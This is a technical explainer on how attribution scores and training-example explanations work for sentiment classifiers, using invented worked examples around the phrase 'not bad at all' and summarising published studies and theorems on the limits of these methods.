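# Attribution scores and training-example explanations for sentiment classifiers

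## Two ways to explain a sentiment prediction

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels the tone of a text, such as a product review or a sentence about a film, as positive or negative. Businesses use them in market research. Researchers who study explanations favor them because almost anyone can read a review and tell whether the writer was pleased, so a study can recruit ordinary people rather than specialists.

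Many classifiers are neural networks with thousands or millions of learned numbers, and inspecting those numbers reveals very little about why the model classified a particular review as positive. Two kinds of explanation try to show why. An attribution score, also called feature importance, is a number that a method assigns to a word or phrase in the input for its contribution to the model's output. A training-example explanation consists of sentences from the data on which the model was trained. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, give the main reason for wanting examples: scores on input words leave out the training data, a key basis for the model's output.

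### From words to a probability

A small classifier rates the sentence "not bad at all" as positive. It first splits the sentence into tokens, which here are the four words (larger models often split words into pieces too). It then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. A hidden layer, an intermediate stage of the calculation, combines the embeddings.

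*Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014) describes a compact network of this type. A filter, which is a small set of learned weights, slides along the sentence and produces one number for each window of adjacent words. In "not bad at all", a filter two words wide covers "not bad", "bad at" and "at all", so it produces three numbers. The network keeps only the largest, so long and short sentences end up with the same number of values. A filter is one example of a unit, which is a component of a hidden layer with a measurable activation on each input. Designers can use filters of several widths side by side, as *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) explains. One unit may therefore respond to the bigram "not bad" (two adjacent words treated as one feature) while others cover longer phrases.

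The last layer multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products. The sum is the logit, the classifier's score before it becomes a probability. With two labels the conversion is

p(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where z is the logit. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, and a logit of 2 gives 0.88. The curve flattens towards its ends: a rise in the logit from 0 to 1 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while a rise from 4 to 5 lifts it only from 0.982 to 0.993. A word can thus have a sizeable effect on the logit and almost none on the probability, and anyone who reads attribution scores needs to know which of the two they refer to.

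Simpler classifiers have no hidden layer. Logistic regression, for example, weights features of the text directly. Course slides from Wellesley College use the count of "awesome" and the logarithm of the review's length as example features.

During training, a classifier learns about language from its training set, a collection of labelled texts. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained a logistic regression classifier for each of five Amazon product categories. Each classifier's training set had 200,000 reviews, half of them one-star reviews labelled negative and half five-star reviews labelled positive. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used 70% of a set of 10,662 labelled film review excerpts for training, and neither study wrote a rule about the word "not" into its models.

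### What a person sees

For "not bad at all", an attribution display prints the sentence and colours the words. To use made-up numbers, "not" might appear in strong green with +1.2 beneath it, "bad" in pale red with −0.4, and "at" and "all" almost uncoloured. If the method scores phrases, the display might show "not bad" in a single green block. Some displays leave out the sign. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) point out in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* that one common way of reducing a gradient to a single number per word makes it impossible to tell whether a word pushed the prediction towards the label or away from it.

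A training-example display leaves the input uncoloured and lists a few training sentences under it with their labels, such as "not bad for a sequel" (positive), "the soup was not bad at all" (positive) and "bad from start to finish" (negative). It may also show scores. In an invented example by Madsen and colleagues, the input is "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy". The sentences listed below it are "a delightfully unpredictable, hilarious comedy", with a score of 3.82, and "loud and thoroughly obnoxious comedy", with a score of −1.51, where the minus sign marks negative influence.

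Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, reserve the word "explanation" for output presented in terms its audience can understand. By their definition, a table of raw values from SHAP, a popular scoring method, is not yet an explanation. This distinction matters for user studies because participants see the scores and the display together, and either can cause a disappointing result.

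### Local and global explanations

A local explanation covers one prediction, and a global explanation covers the model's prediction process as a whole. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) treats this distinction as one of the two main ways to sort explanation methods. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) mentions explanations that fall between the two, which cover groups of inputs such as all the false positives of a certain class.

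Attribution scores can be global or local. A global score for "bad" would probably be strongly negative, since the word mostly appears in complaints, but its local score in "not bad at all" could be close to zero. The two scores can differ like this in a network with hidden units, but not in a logistic regression on single words, where "bad" has the same weight wherever it occurs.

Training-example explanations can also be local or global, and the two are easier to confuse here because a global list of sentences looks exactly like a local one. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) warns that global methods are of limited value for explaining a specific prediction because they represent average behaviour.

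### Four kinds of training sentence

*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) points out that the information in an example depends on how it relates to the input and to the model. Four such relations matter for sentiment classifiers. The right-hand column below gives invented sentences that each method might return for "not bad at all".

| Kind of training sentence | Basis for selection | Possible result |
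|---|---|---|
| Top-activating | Highest activation of one chosen unit | "not dull, not slow, not silly" (positive) |
| Containing a given phrase | Text search for "not bad" | "Not bad to look at, but it broke in a week" (negative) |
| Nearest | Internal representation most similar to the input's | "no complaints whatsoever" (positive) |
| Influential | Largest estimated change in the prediction if the sentence were removed or reweighted | "a truly bad film" (positive, by a labelling error) |

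In *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) find a unit's top-activating sentences by running the whole training set through the trained network again, averaging the unit's activation over the positions in each sentence, and keeping the sentences with the highest averages. In a non-sentiment example, one unit is associated with the words "legal", "law" and "legislative", but its top sentences include "Animal feed must be safe for animal health", which contains none of them. Na and colleagues therefore treat training sentences that contain a unit's words as a separate set. The ranking doesn't depend on the input being explained, so every review that activates the unit would get the same list. The list is relevant to a particular prediction only if someone chose the unit because it was active on that input.

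A plain text search finds the sentences that contain a phrase. One tool that Qu and colleagues built draws 25 positive and 25 negative training reviews that contain a given word. Once someone has chosen the word, the model has no role in the search, so the search would return the same examples for a classifier that ignored "not bad" as for one that relied on it.

The nearest training sentences depend on the model if the comparison uses the model's internal representations, often those of the layer just before the output. Poché and colleagues note that comparing raw inputs analyses the data more than the model. With internal representations, the nearest sentence to "not bad at all" may be one that shares no words with it, such as "no complaints whatsoever".

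Influential training sentences are the ones whose removal or reweighting would change the prediction most. Methods estimate this effect because retraining the model once for every sentence would be too slow. An influential sentence need not resemble the input. *AIDE* (2024) adds that outliers and mislabelled examples can have high influence on many predictions just because they are unusual.

Some authors treat similar and influential training examples as one category. In a chapter headed "Similar examples", Madsen and colleagues define influential examples as training examples that resemble the input in terms of the model's understanding, then describe methods that estimate the effect of removing an example from the training set. The evidence is against treating the two as interchangeable. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found only a modest correlation between similarity rankings and influence-type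 rankings on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of labelled sentences from film reviews, and they state that similarity does not guarantee influence. Outside sentiment, *RelatIF* (2020) reports an overlap of under 3% between the most influential examples and the nearest neighbours in both models it compares.

### What an explanation licenses

An explanation justifies a conclusion when the conclusion follows from how the explanation was made, without extra assumptions. Suppose that deleting "bad" from "not bad at all" raises the logit by 0.4. This result justifies a claim about that deletion in that sentence. Claiming that "bad" also lowers the logit in other reviews requires assuming that the model handles the word the same way there. Similarly, a list of training reviews that contain "not bad" justifies claims about the training set, but showing that the model uses the phrase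 requires more evidence.

The conclusions a score supports also depend on what its designers meant by "contribution". *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) lists several meanings in use, including sensitivity, relevance, local influence and Shapley values, which divide credit using a rule from game theory. Two displays that use different meanings could both color the word "not" green but support different conclusions.

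Readers often assume, without noticing, that a feature with a high score must be informative for the task. *Feature salience* (2026) traces the appeal of this assumption to a well-known case from image classification, in which an attribution map highlighted a photographer's watermark in a task of telling cars from horses. The researchers also established that the watermark was associated with one of the classes. Together, the two findings gave rise to a persuasive story that such maps systematically reveal what a model has learned, which is more than either finding supports.

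*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) adds a mathematical result in the same direction. It considers methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the model's output relative to some baseline, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. SHAP is one such method. The paper proves that, for moderately rich classes of model, these methods can fail to beat random guessing when someone uses the scores to infer the model's behaviour. The theorem rules out a general guarantee but does not show that every use of the scores fails.

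Faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, is a related but separate matter. The deletion score of 0.4 may be exact, but it still measures only the effect of deletion.

### What user studies measure

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) sorts 97 papers with user studies by what they measured: trust, understanding, usability, and how well a person and a model perform together. Five narrower outcomes are useful for sentiment classifiers.

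Preference is what people say they like or find convincing. Hase and Bansal, for instance, asked people to rate from 1 to 7 whether an explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Simulatability is how well a person can predict the model's outputs. In forward simulation, the person predicts the output on new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output for an edited version, such as one with "not bad at all" changed to "not good at all". Hase and Bansal measured people's accuracy before and after they saw explanations. They chose the original inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, because otherwise participants could score well by judging the sentiment themselves.

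Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Fault finding means discovering a problem in the model or its data, such as a dependence on a word that should not matter. Rong and colleagues classify it under usability, as detecting undesired behaviour.

An explanation can improve one of these outcomes without improving another, because the tasks require different knowledge. Readers can rate an explanation without checking it against the model, so they may give a high rating to a tidy display that matches their own view of the sentence, whether or not it is accurate. Forward simulation requires a general idea of how the model behaves, while counterfactual simulation requires a sense of which words supported a particular prediction. Someone who can predict all of the model's outputs may still not know which ones are wrong.

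Relying more on a model can make a person less accurate. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 reviews correctly, and a person agrees with it on 70 of those 80 and on 10 of the 20 it gets wrong. The person labels 80 reviews correctly, 70 by agreeing with the model and 10 by overruling it. If a persuasive explanation raises agreement to 78 of the 80 and 19 of the 20, the person agrees with the model on 97 reviews instead of 80 but labels only 79 correctly.

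An explanation can help people find faults without helping them do anything else. For example, an engineer who spots a mislabelled sentence in a list of influential training examples knows what to correct, but is hardly better at predicting the model's output on the next review.

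## How attribution scores are computed for words and bigrams

An attribution score compares a model's output on a text with its output on a reference input, such as the same text without one word or a text with no words. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat the reference as one of several choices that define a scoring method, and conclude that every method involves such choices.

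Suppose a classifier has a weight of −0.8 for "not", −1.5 for "bad" and +2.9 for the bigram "not bad". All other weights and the constant term are 0. The logit for "not bad at all" is −0.8 − 1.5 + 2.9 = +0.6, which gives a probability of about 0.65 that the sentence is positive. All the invented scores below refer to the logit.

### Linear coefficients

A linear classifier computes its logit as a weighted sum,

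z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

where x_j is 1 if feature j occurs in the text and 0 if it doesn't, w_j is the weight the classifier learned for that feature, and b is a constant. The attribution score of feature j is w_j x_j. So "bad" scores −1.5, "not" scores −0.8, and the bigram has its own score of +2.9.

The score for feature j compares the text's list of features with the same list with j switched off. For "bad" in "not bad at all", no sentence matches the second list, because a text can't contain "not bad" without containing "bad". The −1.5 for "bad" is the word's whole effect in "bad at all", but only part of its effect in "not bad at all", where removing the word also removes the bigram's +2.9. A display that colours only single words would leave out the +2.9 and show two negative words under a positive prediction.

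### Deletion

Deletion, also called occlusion, needs no access to the model's weights. It runs the model on the full text and again without word i, and takes the difference:

score of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i).

Without "bad", the sentence becomes "not at all" and the logit is −0.8, so "bad" scores 0.6 − (−0.8) = +1.4. Without "not", the logit is −1.5, so "not" scores +2.1. Both scores are positive because each word supports the positive prediction when the other is present. Removing "bad" cuts the probability of a positive label from 0.65 to 0.31, and removing "not" cuts it to 0.18. "At" and "all" score 0.

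The two scores add up to 3.5, far more than the logit. Either deletion destroys the bigram, so the sum counts its +2.9 twice.

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applies deletion to three recurrent networks (networks that read a sentence word by word) trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. A word's score is the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label when the word is deleted, averaged over the test sentences containing it. "Greatest" scored 9.5 in the most accurate network and 0.7 in the least accurate one. In this version, a negative score instead means that the network does better without the word, whatever the sentiment of the sentence. For example, "skip" scored −0.83 in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", which is praise, because deleting "skip" made the network more likely to classify it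 as positive.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) deletes many random combinations of words and fits a simple linear model to the results. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out the default procedure for a text with d distinct words:

1. Pick a number s between 1 and d at random and delete s randomly chosen words, with all their repeats. Do this 5,000 times.
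2. Run the classifier on every damaged copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy the weight exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν²), so that copies with few deletions count most. The bandwidth ν is 0.25 by default.
4. Fit a weighted linear regression, with a mild penalty on large coefficients, that predicts the output from the words still present. Its coefficients are the scores.

The reference is therefore a set of copies of the sentence, each with one or more words removed. In a four-word sentence, a copy missing one word has a weight of 0.87, a copy missing two has 0.50, and a copy missing three has 0.14.

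LIME normally records a probability. If it records the logit instead, and makes so many copies that chance and the penalty no longer matter, it gives "not" +1.06 and "bad" +0.36. It also gives "at" and "all" −0.23 each, although the classifier ignores both words. This happens because LIME always deletes at least one word, so any copy of this sentence that keeps "not bad" has lost "at" or "all", and the regression scores reflect that correlation.

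The sign of a word's score can depend on the bandwidth ν. With a very large ν, which weights all copies equally, the score for "bad" changes from +0.36 to −0.29. Mardaoui and Garreau found the same effect in a real explanation, where the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

Scores also vary from run to run because each run deletes different words. The four-word example has only 15 possible deletions, so 5,000 copies include each one many times. A review with 30 distinct words has more than a billion, so any one run tries only a tiny fraction of them. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the scores settle towards fixed values as the number of copies grows. But the number of copies their proof requires grows with the ninth power of d and with e^(10/ν²), which is e^160 at the default bandwidth.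 The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that scores from 5,000 copies are close to those fixed values.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide credit for the logit among the words in a text. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the logit when that word is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the words one at a time to an empty text.

If "bad" is added before "not", the logit changes by −1.5. If it is added after "not", the bigram forms and the logit moves from −0.8 to +0.6, a change of +1.4. The two orders are equally common, so the Shapley value of "bad" is (−1.5 + 1.4)/2 = −0.05. For "not", the changes are −0.8 and +2.1, which average +0.65. The two values add up to 0.6, the difference in logit between the full sentence and the empty text.

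Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give the general formula behind SHAP. For n words it is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every set of words that leaves out word j, and v(S) is the model's output when only the words in S are known. Twenty words form more than a million sets, so SHAP software usually approximates the sum.

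The scores also depend on how unknown words are handled. The calculation above deletes them. Günther and colleagues describe two common alternatives, both of which average the model's output over possible replacements. The interventional version draws replacements without regard to the known words, and the observational version draws only replacements that fit them. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two agree only when the features are independent, and the words of a sentence rarely are. Under the observational version, even "at", which has a weight of zero in the invented classifier, could get a nonzero score. If "at all" appears mostly in sentences with "not", then knowing that "at" is present changes the expected logit.

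In a linear model, SHAP can give a word a nonzero score even when the review doesn't contain it. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, an undated essay defending explanation methods, gives the SHAP score in a linear model as the coefficient times the feature's value, minus the feature's average effect. Suppose a classifier uses only single words, "bad" has a weight of −1.5, and one review in ten contains it. "Bad" then scores −1.35 in a review that contains it and +0.15 in a review that doesn't.

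### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its input. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input number changes slightly. The method starts from a baseline x′, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

score of input i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The inputs to a neural text classifier are the numbers in each word's embedding, and adding up the attribution scores for those numbers gives the word's score. The baseline may be a row of zeros or the embedding of a placeholder.

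The invented classifier has no embeddings, but each word can be represented by a variable that runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). If n is the variable for "not" and b is the variable for "bad", the logit is −0.8n − 1.5b + 2.9nb. The gradient for "bad" is −1.5 + 2.9n. As n and b increase together from 0 to 1, this gradient rises from −1.5, which is the coefficient of "bad", to +1.4, which is its deletion score. Its average is −0.05. The gradient for "not" averages +0.65.

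The integrated gradients scores match the Shapley values only because of how the bigram term depends on the dials n and b. If that term were 2.9nb², the classifier would give the same logit to every real sentence, because each dial is then at 0 (absent) or 1 (present). But integrated gradients would give different scores, +0.43 for "bad" and +0.17 for "not". The scores can therefore depend on how the classifier treats half-present words, which don't occur in any text.

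### Why one word has several correct scores

| Method | "not" | "bad" | "at", "all" (each) | Meaning of the score for "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | −0.80 | −1.50 | 0 | Effect of the word where "not" doesn't precede it |
| Deletion | +2.10 | +1.40 | 0 | Effect of removing the word from this sentence |
| LIME | +1.06 | +0.36 | −0.23 | Slope of a linear fit to damaged copies |
| Shapley value | +0.65 | −0.05 | 0 | Average effect of adding the word, over all orders |
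| Integrated gradients | +0.65 | −0.05 | 0 | Average gradient on the way from an empty text |

Every row describes the same model correctly. The methods disagree only because of the bigram. If its weight were 0, all five would give "not" −0.8 and "bad" −1.5. Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is right, and the table supports their view. A reader needs the deletion score to find out whether the prediction would stay the same without "bad", but can use Shapley values to divide the logit of 0.6 among the words with nothing left over.

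Readers can misjudge a word's importance if they mistake one kind of score for another. For example, "bad" has a Shapley value of only −0.05 because two large effects nearly cancel, but removing the word reverses the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reports a related problem with Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false. For arbitrarily many of these functions, Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

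### Scoring "not bad" as one unit

If we now treat "not bad" as a single item that is either present or absent, deleting it lowers the logit from 0.6 to 0, so it scores +0.6. Its Shapley value, LIME score and integrated-gradients score are also +0.6. "At" and "all" score 0 under every method, even LIME. The methods agree because the model's only interaction, between "not" and "bad", is now inside a single item.

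This +0.6 is easy to confuse with the bigram's coefficient of +2.9. The phrase as a whole adds 0.6 to the logit, while the coefficient is the difference between that total and the sum of the two words' separate contributions, 0.6 − (−0.8) − (−1.5) = 2.9. Displaying both could be useful, since +0.6 is the phrase's effect on the prediction and +2.9 shows that the classifier has learned something about the combination.

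A group score doesn't separate the contribution of "not" from that of "bad", and someone has to choose the groups. Adjacent pairs are the obvious choice, but they miss the link between "not" and "bad" in "not at all bad", and overlapping pairs share words, so their scores can't simply be added. Contextual decomposition, which follows a phrase's own contribution through the layers of a network, also requires someone to choose the phrases. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers a theoretical reason to use groups despite these drawbacks. It shows that scores for single features can't capture some very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and it proves a positive result for group scores.

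### Sentences the model never saw

Deletion, LIME and Shapley values all require running the model on text with words removed. Deletion can leave phrases such as "bad at all", which few reviewers write, and a LIME copy of a long review may keep only a few scattered words. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) examines what happens when such inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning that they don't come from the distribution of the training texts.

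Their objection to scoring a word by replacing it is that people expect the score to reflect what the model learned from its data, and on strange inputs it may reflect something else. The usual objection is that nobody can tell whether the missing word or the strangeness of the input changed the output. They think this is too weak, because for one trained model, replacing the word is clearly what changed the output.

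Their example is a version of BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model, trained to rate single words from a sentiment dictionary. The method scores a word by comparing the model's output for that word with its output for the placeholder that marks a hidden word, given alone. The dictionary doesn't contain the placeholder, so the sentiment training never taught the model what to output for it. That output depends largely on the model's starting point and training settings, and it affects every score.

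How the software removes a word also matters. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes a version of LIME that replaces the word with the token reserved for unknown words, whereas other versions delete it. Hase and colleagues compared five removal techniques on SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for testing logical inference. They removed the same random words with each technique and treated a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of stranger input. On SST-2, setting BERT's word embeddings to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the placeholder. With RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, deleting words lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than hiding them from the model's attention mechanism. Averaging over plausible replacement words was regularly more than 10 points worse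 than the best technique.

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose training the model on damaged text from the start, by adding to each training batch a copy of every input with most of its words removed and the label unchanged. This reduced test accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but improved accuracy on damaged SNLI inputs by up to 22.9 points. A company can't use this method to explain decisions its classifier has already made, because the new scores would describe the retrained classifier.

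### How far methods agree on real reviews

In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) compared the highest-scoring words from several methods on Yelp reviews and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Their models included a linear classifier, XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees), a recurrent network and BERT. For each model, they scored words with LIME, SHAP and a built-in measure, such as the linear classifier's coefficients or the networks' attention weights.

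For one review, a friendly account of a burrito restaurant, the built-in measure and LIME share nine of their top ten words for XGBoost, five for the linear classifier, and only one, "enough", for BERT. The result for the linear classifier is surprising because a linear model should be the easiest for LIME to explain. One possible reason is that LIME's score for a word is approximately the word's coefficient multiplied by its TF-IDF value, as Mardaoui and Garreau showed. The TF-IDF value depends on how often the word occurs in the text and how rare it is elsewhere, so ranking words by this product can give a different order from ranking them by coefficient.

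A single review is weak evidence, but the averages show the same pattern. Agreement between methods was generally lower for the recurrent network than for the simpler models, with especially low agreement between LIME and SHAP. Agreement was also mostly lower for longer texts, and comparing only the top word didn't reliably improve it. Nearly all pairs of methods still agreed more than expected by chance.

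Lai and colleagues also compared different models using the same method. On Yelp, the top ten words by built-in importance for the linear classifier and for BERT had an average overlap of 0.18, or about three shared words. Two models can reach the same label through different words, so this figure is not evidence against the scores.

The overlap measure probably understates disagreement between methods, because it ranks words by the size of their scores and ignores the sign. In the invented example, all five methods put "not" and "bad" in the top two, so the measure would show perfect agreement even though the score for "bad" ranged from −1.5 to +1.4.

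These experiments used BERT, RoBERTa and older models, and their figures may not carry over to a large language model prompted to label reviews. Deletion and LIME work on such a model if the service returns a probability or a score, but integrated gradients requires access to the model's internals. The user also has to decide whether the prompt's instructions count as part of the input.

### The impossibility theorem and later work

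The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to scores that are both complete and linear. Shapley values and integrated gradients are complete, as 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.6 illustrates, but deletion scores aren't. Neural networks easily meet the theorem's condition on the class of models. Under the theorem, a test built on the scores can't be guaranteed to beat random guessing, that is, to detect a behaviour more often than it raises a false alarm.

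Changing the weights of the invented classifier illustrates the result but doesn't prove it. If the weight of "bad" is −3.5 and that of the bigram is +4.9, "Not bad at all" still has a logit of 0.6, and deleting "bad" still lowers it by 1.4, but the Shapley value of "bad" falls from −0.05 to −1.05. If the weights are +1.5 and −0.1 instead, the Shapley value is +1.45 and the effect of deletion is still 1.4. The effect of deletion can't be worked out from the Shapley value alone. A flexible model can behave one way on the sentence being explained and almost any way on other inputs, and a complete score mixes the two behaviours.

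The theorem concerns what people can infer from attribution scores that satisfy completeness and linearity, as SHAP scores do. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a different claim, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly, many times if necessary. For example, one can test whether a prediction depends on "bad" by removing the word and checking whether the prediction changes. Bilodeau and colleagues experimented on tables and images, but Hase and colleagues have a comparable result for text. On five tasks, none of them sentiment, Hase and colleagues looked for small sets of words that were enough on their own to preserve a prediction. Trying random sets and keeping the best one beat choosing words by LIME score in 9 of 10 comparisons, with a similar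 number of model runs.

Later theory has mostly extended the result. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models to a less complex set than the prediction alone does. By that standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. Working with tabular data, they suggest that developers either vouch for a model's simplicity or provide explanations that hold across a region around the input. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows separately that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops one of the theorem's conditions, completeness, as too restrictive. It keeps linearity and builds scores up from very simple functions whose explanations are uncontroversial.

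The essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* argues for continuing to use these methods. It doesn't discuss the theorem by name, but it argues that a misleading example shows only that a method can fail, and that a method should be judged by whether it does more good than harm in use. Its author has usually found that different methods give a coherent picture of the same model. This is a fair answer to anyone who would abandon attribution scores altogether. However, the essay's worked examples are linear and additive models, in which features don't interact, and it concedes that interactions make SHAP harder to interpret. Negation is an interaction, so the defence is weaker for a sentiment classifier that handles "not bad" correctly.

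## Retrieving the training sentences that activate a unit or a bigram

The sentences that activate a unit most strongly show what it responds to across many inputs, whereas an attribution score applies to the words of one input. Finding these sentences requires no extra labels or retraining.

Several earlier studies of text networks started from a concept and looked for a unit that matched it. For example, in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found a single unit that performs sentiment analysis in a language model trained without sentiment labels. Na and colleagues instead started from each unit and looked for the words and phrases in the training data that activate it.

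### From top sentences to aligned phrases

The networks in this work read text character by character. The sentiment classifier, trained on Yelp reviews, has four blocks of convolutional layers with 64, 128, 256 and 512 units. For each unit u, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run every training sentence s through the network and average the unit's activation over all Z positions: a_u(s) = (1/Z) Σ_l A_u^l(s), where A_u^l(s) is the activation at position l.
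2. Rank the sentences by this average and keep the top 10.
3. Parse these 10 sentences into their grammatical parts. Every word and phrase becomes a candidate concept, and so does every morpheme, a meaningful part of a word such as the "s" in "balls".
4. Repeat each candidate until the text is as long as an average training sentence, as in "very disappointing very disappointing very disappointing" and so on.
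5. Run each repeated text through the network and record the unit's average activation. This number is the degree of alignment between the unit and the candidate, DoA(u, c) = a_u(r), where r is the text that repeats candidate c.
6. Keep the 3 candidates with the highest degree of alignment.

The result is a list of sentences and a short list of phrases that summarises them. On Yelp, the phrases include "worst", "2 stars" and "awful".

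Na and colleagues tested each phrase by repeating it many times, because the alternatives they tried all favoured long phrases. One alternative was occlusion, which replaces a candidate word or phrase with meaningless characters and measures how far the unit's activation falls. Hiding "hit the ball" also hides "hit", so the phrase tends to score higher than the word even if "the ball" contributes little.

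Pointwise mutual information compares how often a phrase occurs in the top sentences with how often it occurs in the whole training set. Suppose "worst" occurs in 2,000 of 100,000 training sentences and in 8 of the top 10. It is then 40 times as common in the top sentences as in the whole set. If "absolute worst place" occurs in only one training sentence, and that sentence is in the top 10, its ratio is 10,000, so it ranks above "worst".

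Repeating each candidate makes all the input texts the same length. If a unit responds only to "disappointing", a text that repeats this word alone keeps the unit active throughout, while a text that repeats "very disappointing" activates it only intermittently, so the single word ranks first. Because no reviewer writes such texts, the degree of alignment has the same weakness as deletion scores. Both depend on how the network treats inputs unlike anything in its training data.

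### How selective the units are

To check the alignments, Na and colleagues measured each unit's selectivity:

Sel_u = (μ₊ − μ₋) / (max a_u(s) − min a_u(s)).

μ₊ is the unit's average activation on a set of texts that should activate it, and μ₋ is its average on training sentences that contain none of its aligned concepts. The denominator is the range of the unit's activation over the training set. If a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 5, with μ₊ = 2.0 and μ₋ = 0.5, its selectivity is 0.3.

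They calculated μ₊ in four ways. Selectivity was highest for the repeated concepts, by a clear margin in every dataset. Single copies of the concepts and real training sentences that contain them came next, and random training sentences had the lowest selectivity, close to zero. The order was the same whether they kept 1, 3, 5 or 10 concepts per unit.

The repeated texts' first-place ranking is weak evidence, because the method chose those concepts for how strongly they activate the unit when repeated. The result for real sentences is stronger evidence, but those sentences come from the same training set and include the ten from which the concepts were taken. Testing on new reviews would be cleaner.

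Na and colleagues also report that over 90% of units in every layer are interpretable. They count a unit as interpretable if repeating one of its concepts activates it more strongly than its top training sentences do. This test only compares activations, so a person reading the top sentences might still see no pattern. Their examples of units that fail the test come from a translation network. One unit's top sentences contained many commas, which the method can hardly detect because it considers only morphemes, words and phrases as candidates. Another unit's top sentences had no consistent pattern.

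The phrase list can miss the sentiment that a unit responds to. In unit 244, in the classifier's last block, each aligned phrase occurs in only one of the top sentences, but all of those sentences share a tone. The paper likens this tone to "positive sentiments" and mentions negativity in the next sentence. "Positive" is probably a slip, since the phrases it quotes are "very disappointing" and "absolute worst place". Readers can see from the full sentences that the unit responds to complaints in general, but they would have to guess this from the phrases alone.

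### A two-word filter as a bigram detector

Retrieval is more precise in a small network that reads whole words, because each filter covers a fixed number of adjacent words. Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, studied such networks on film, electronics and Yelp reviews, with filters two, three and four words wide. A filter has a separate set of weights, called a slot, for each word position. For two words, its score is

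score(w₁ w₂) = ⟨w₁, f(1)⟩ + ⟨w₂, f(2)⟩,

where ⟨w, f(i)⟩ multiplies the numbers in the word's embedding by the weights in slot i and adds up the products.

A sum of two word scores can't by itself capture that "not" and "bad" mean something different together. The network can capture this because the next step turns every negative total into 0. The invented filter below also has a bias, a constant added to every score.

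| Bigram | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Bias | Total | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | +2.0 | +1.5 | −2.5 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| "not awful" | +2.0 | +1.8 | −2.5 | +1.3 | 1.3 |
| "very bad" | +0.2 | +1.5 | −2.5 | −0.8 | 0 |
| "not good" | +2.0 | −1.0 | −2.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| "at all" | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |

Neither "not" nor "bad" alone activates the filter, but the two together do. With an output weight of 2.9, the filter adds 2.9 to the logit for "not bad", the same as the bigram's coefficient in the invented classifier used earlier to compare attribution scores.

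The filter responds more to "not awful" than to "not bad", so its top-activating sentences might not contain "not bad". A plain text search would find every sentence containing the phrase, including any in which the filter's largest value came from a different pair of words. The network keeps only that largest value for each filter, so software can record which pair produced it and return the training sentences in which the pair was "not bad".

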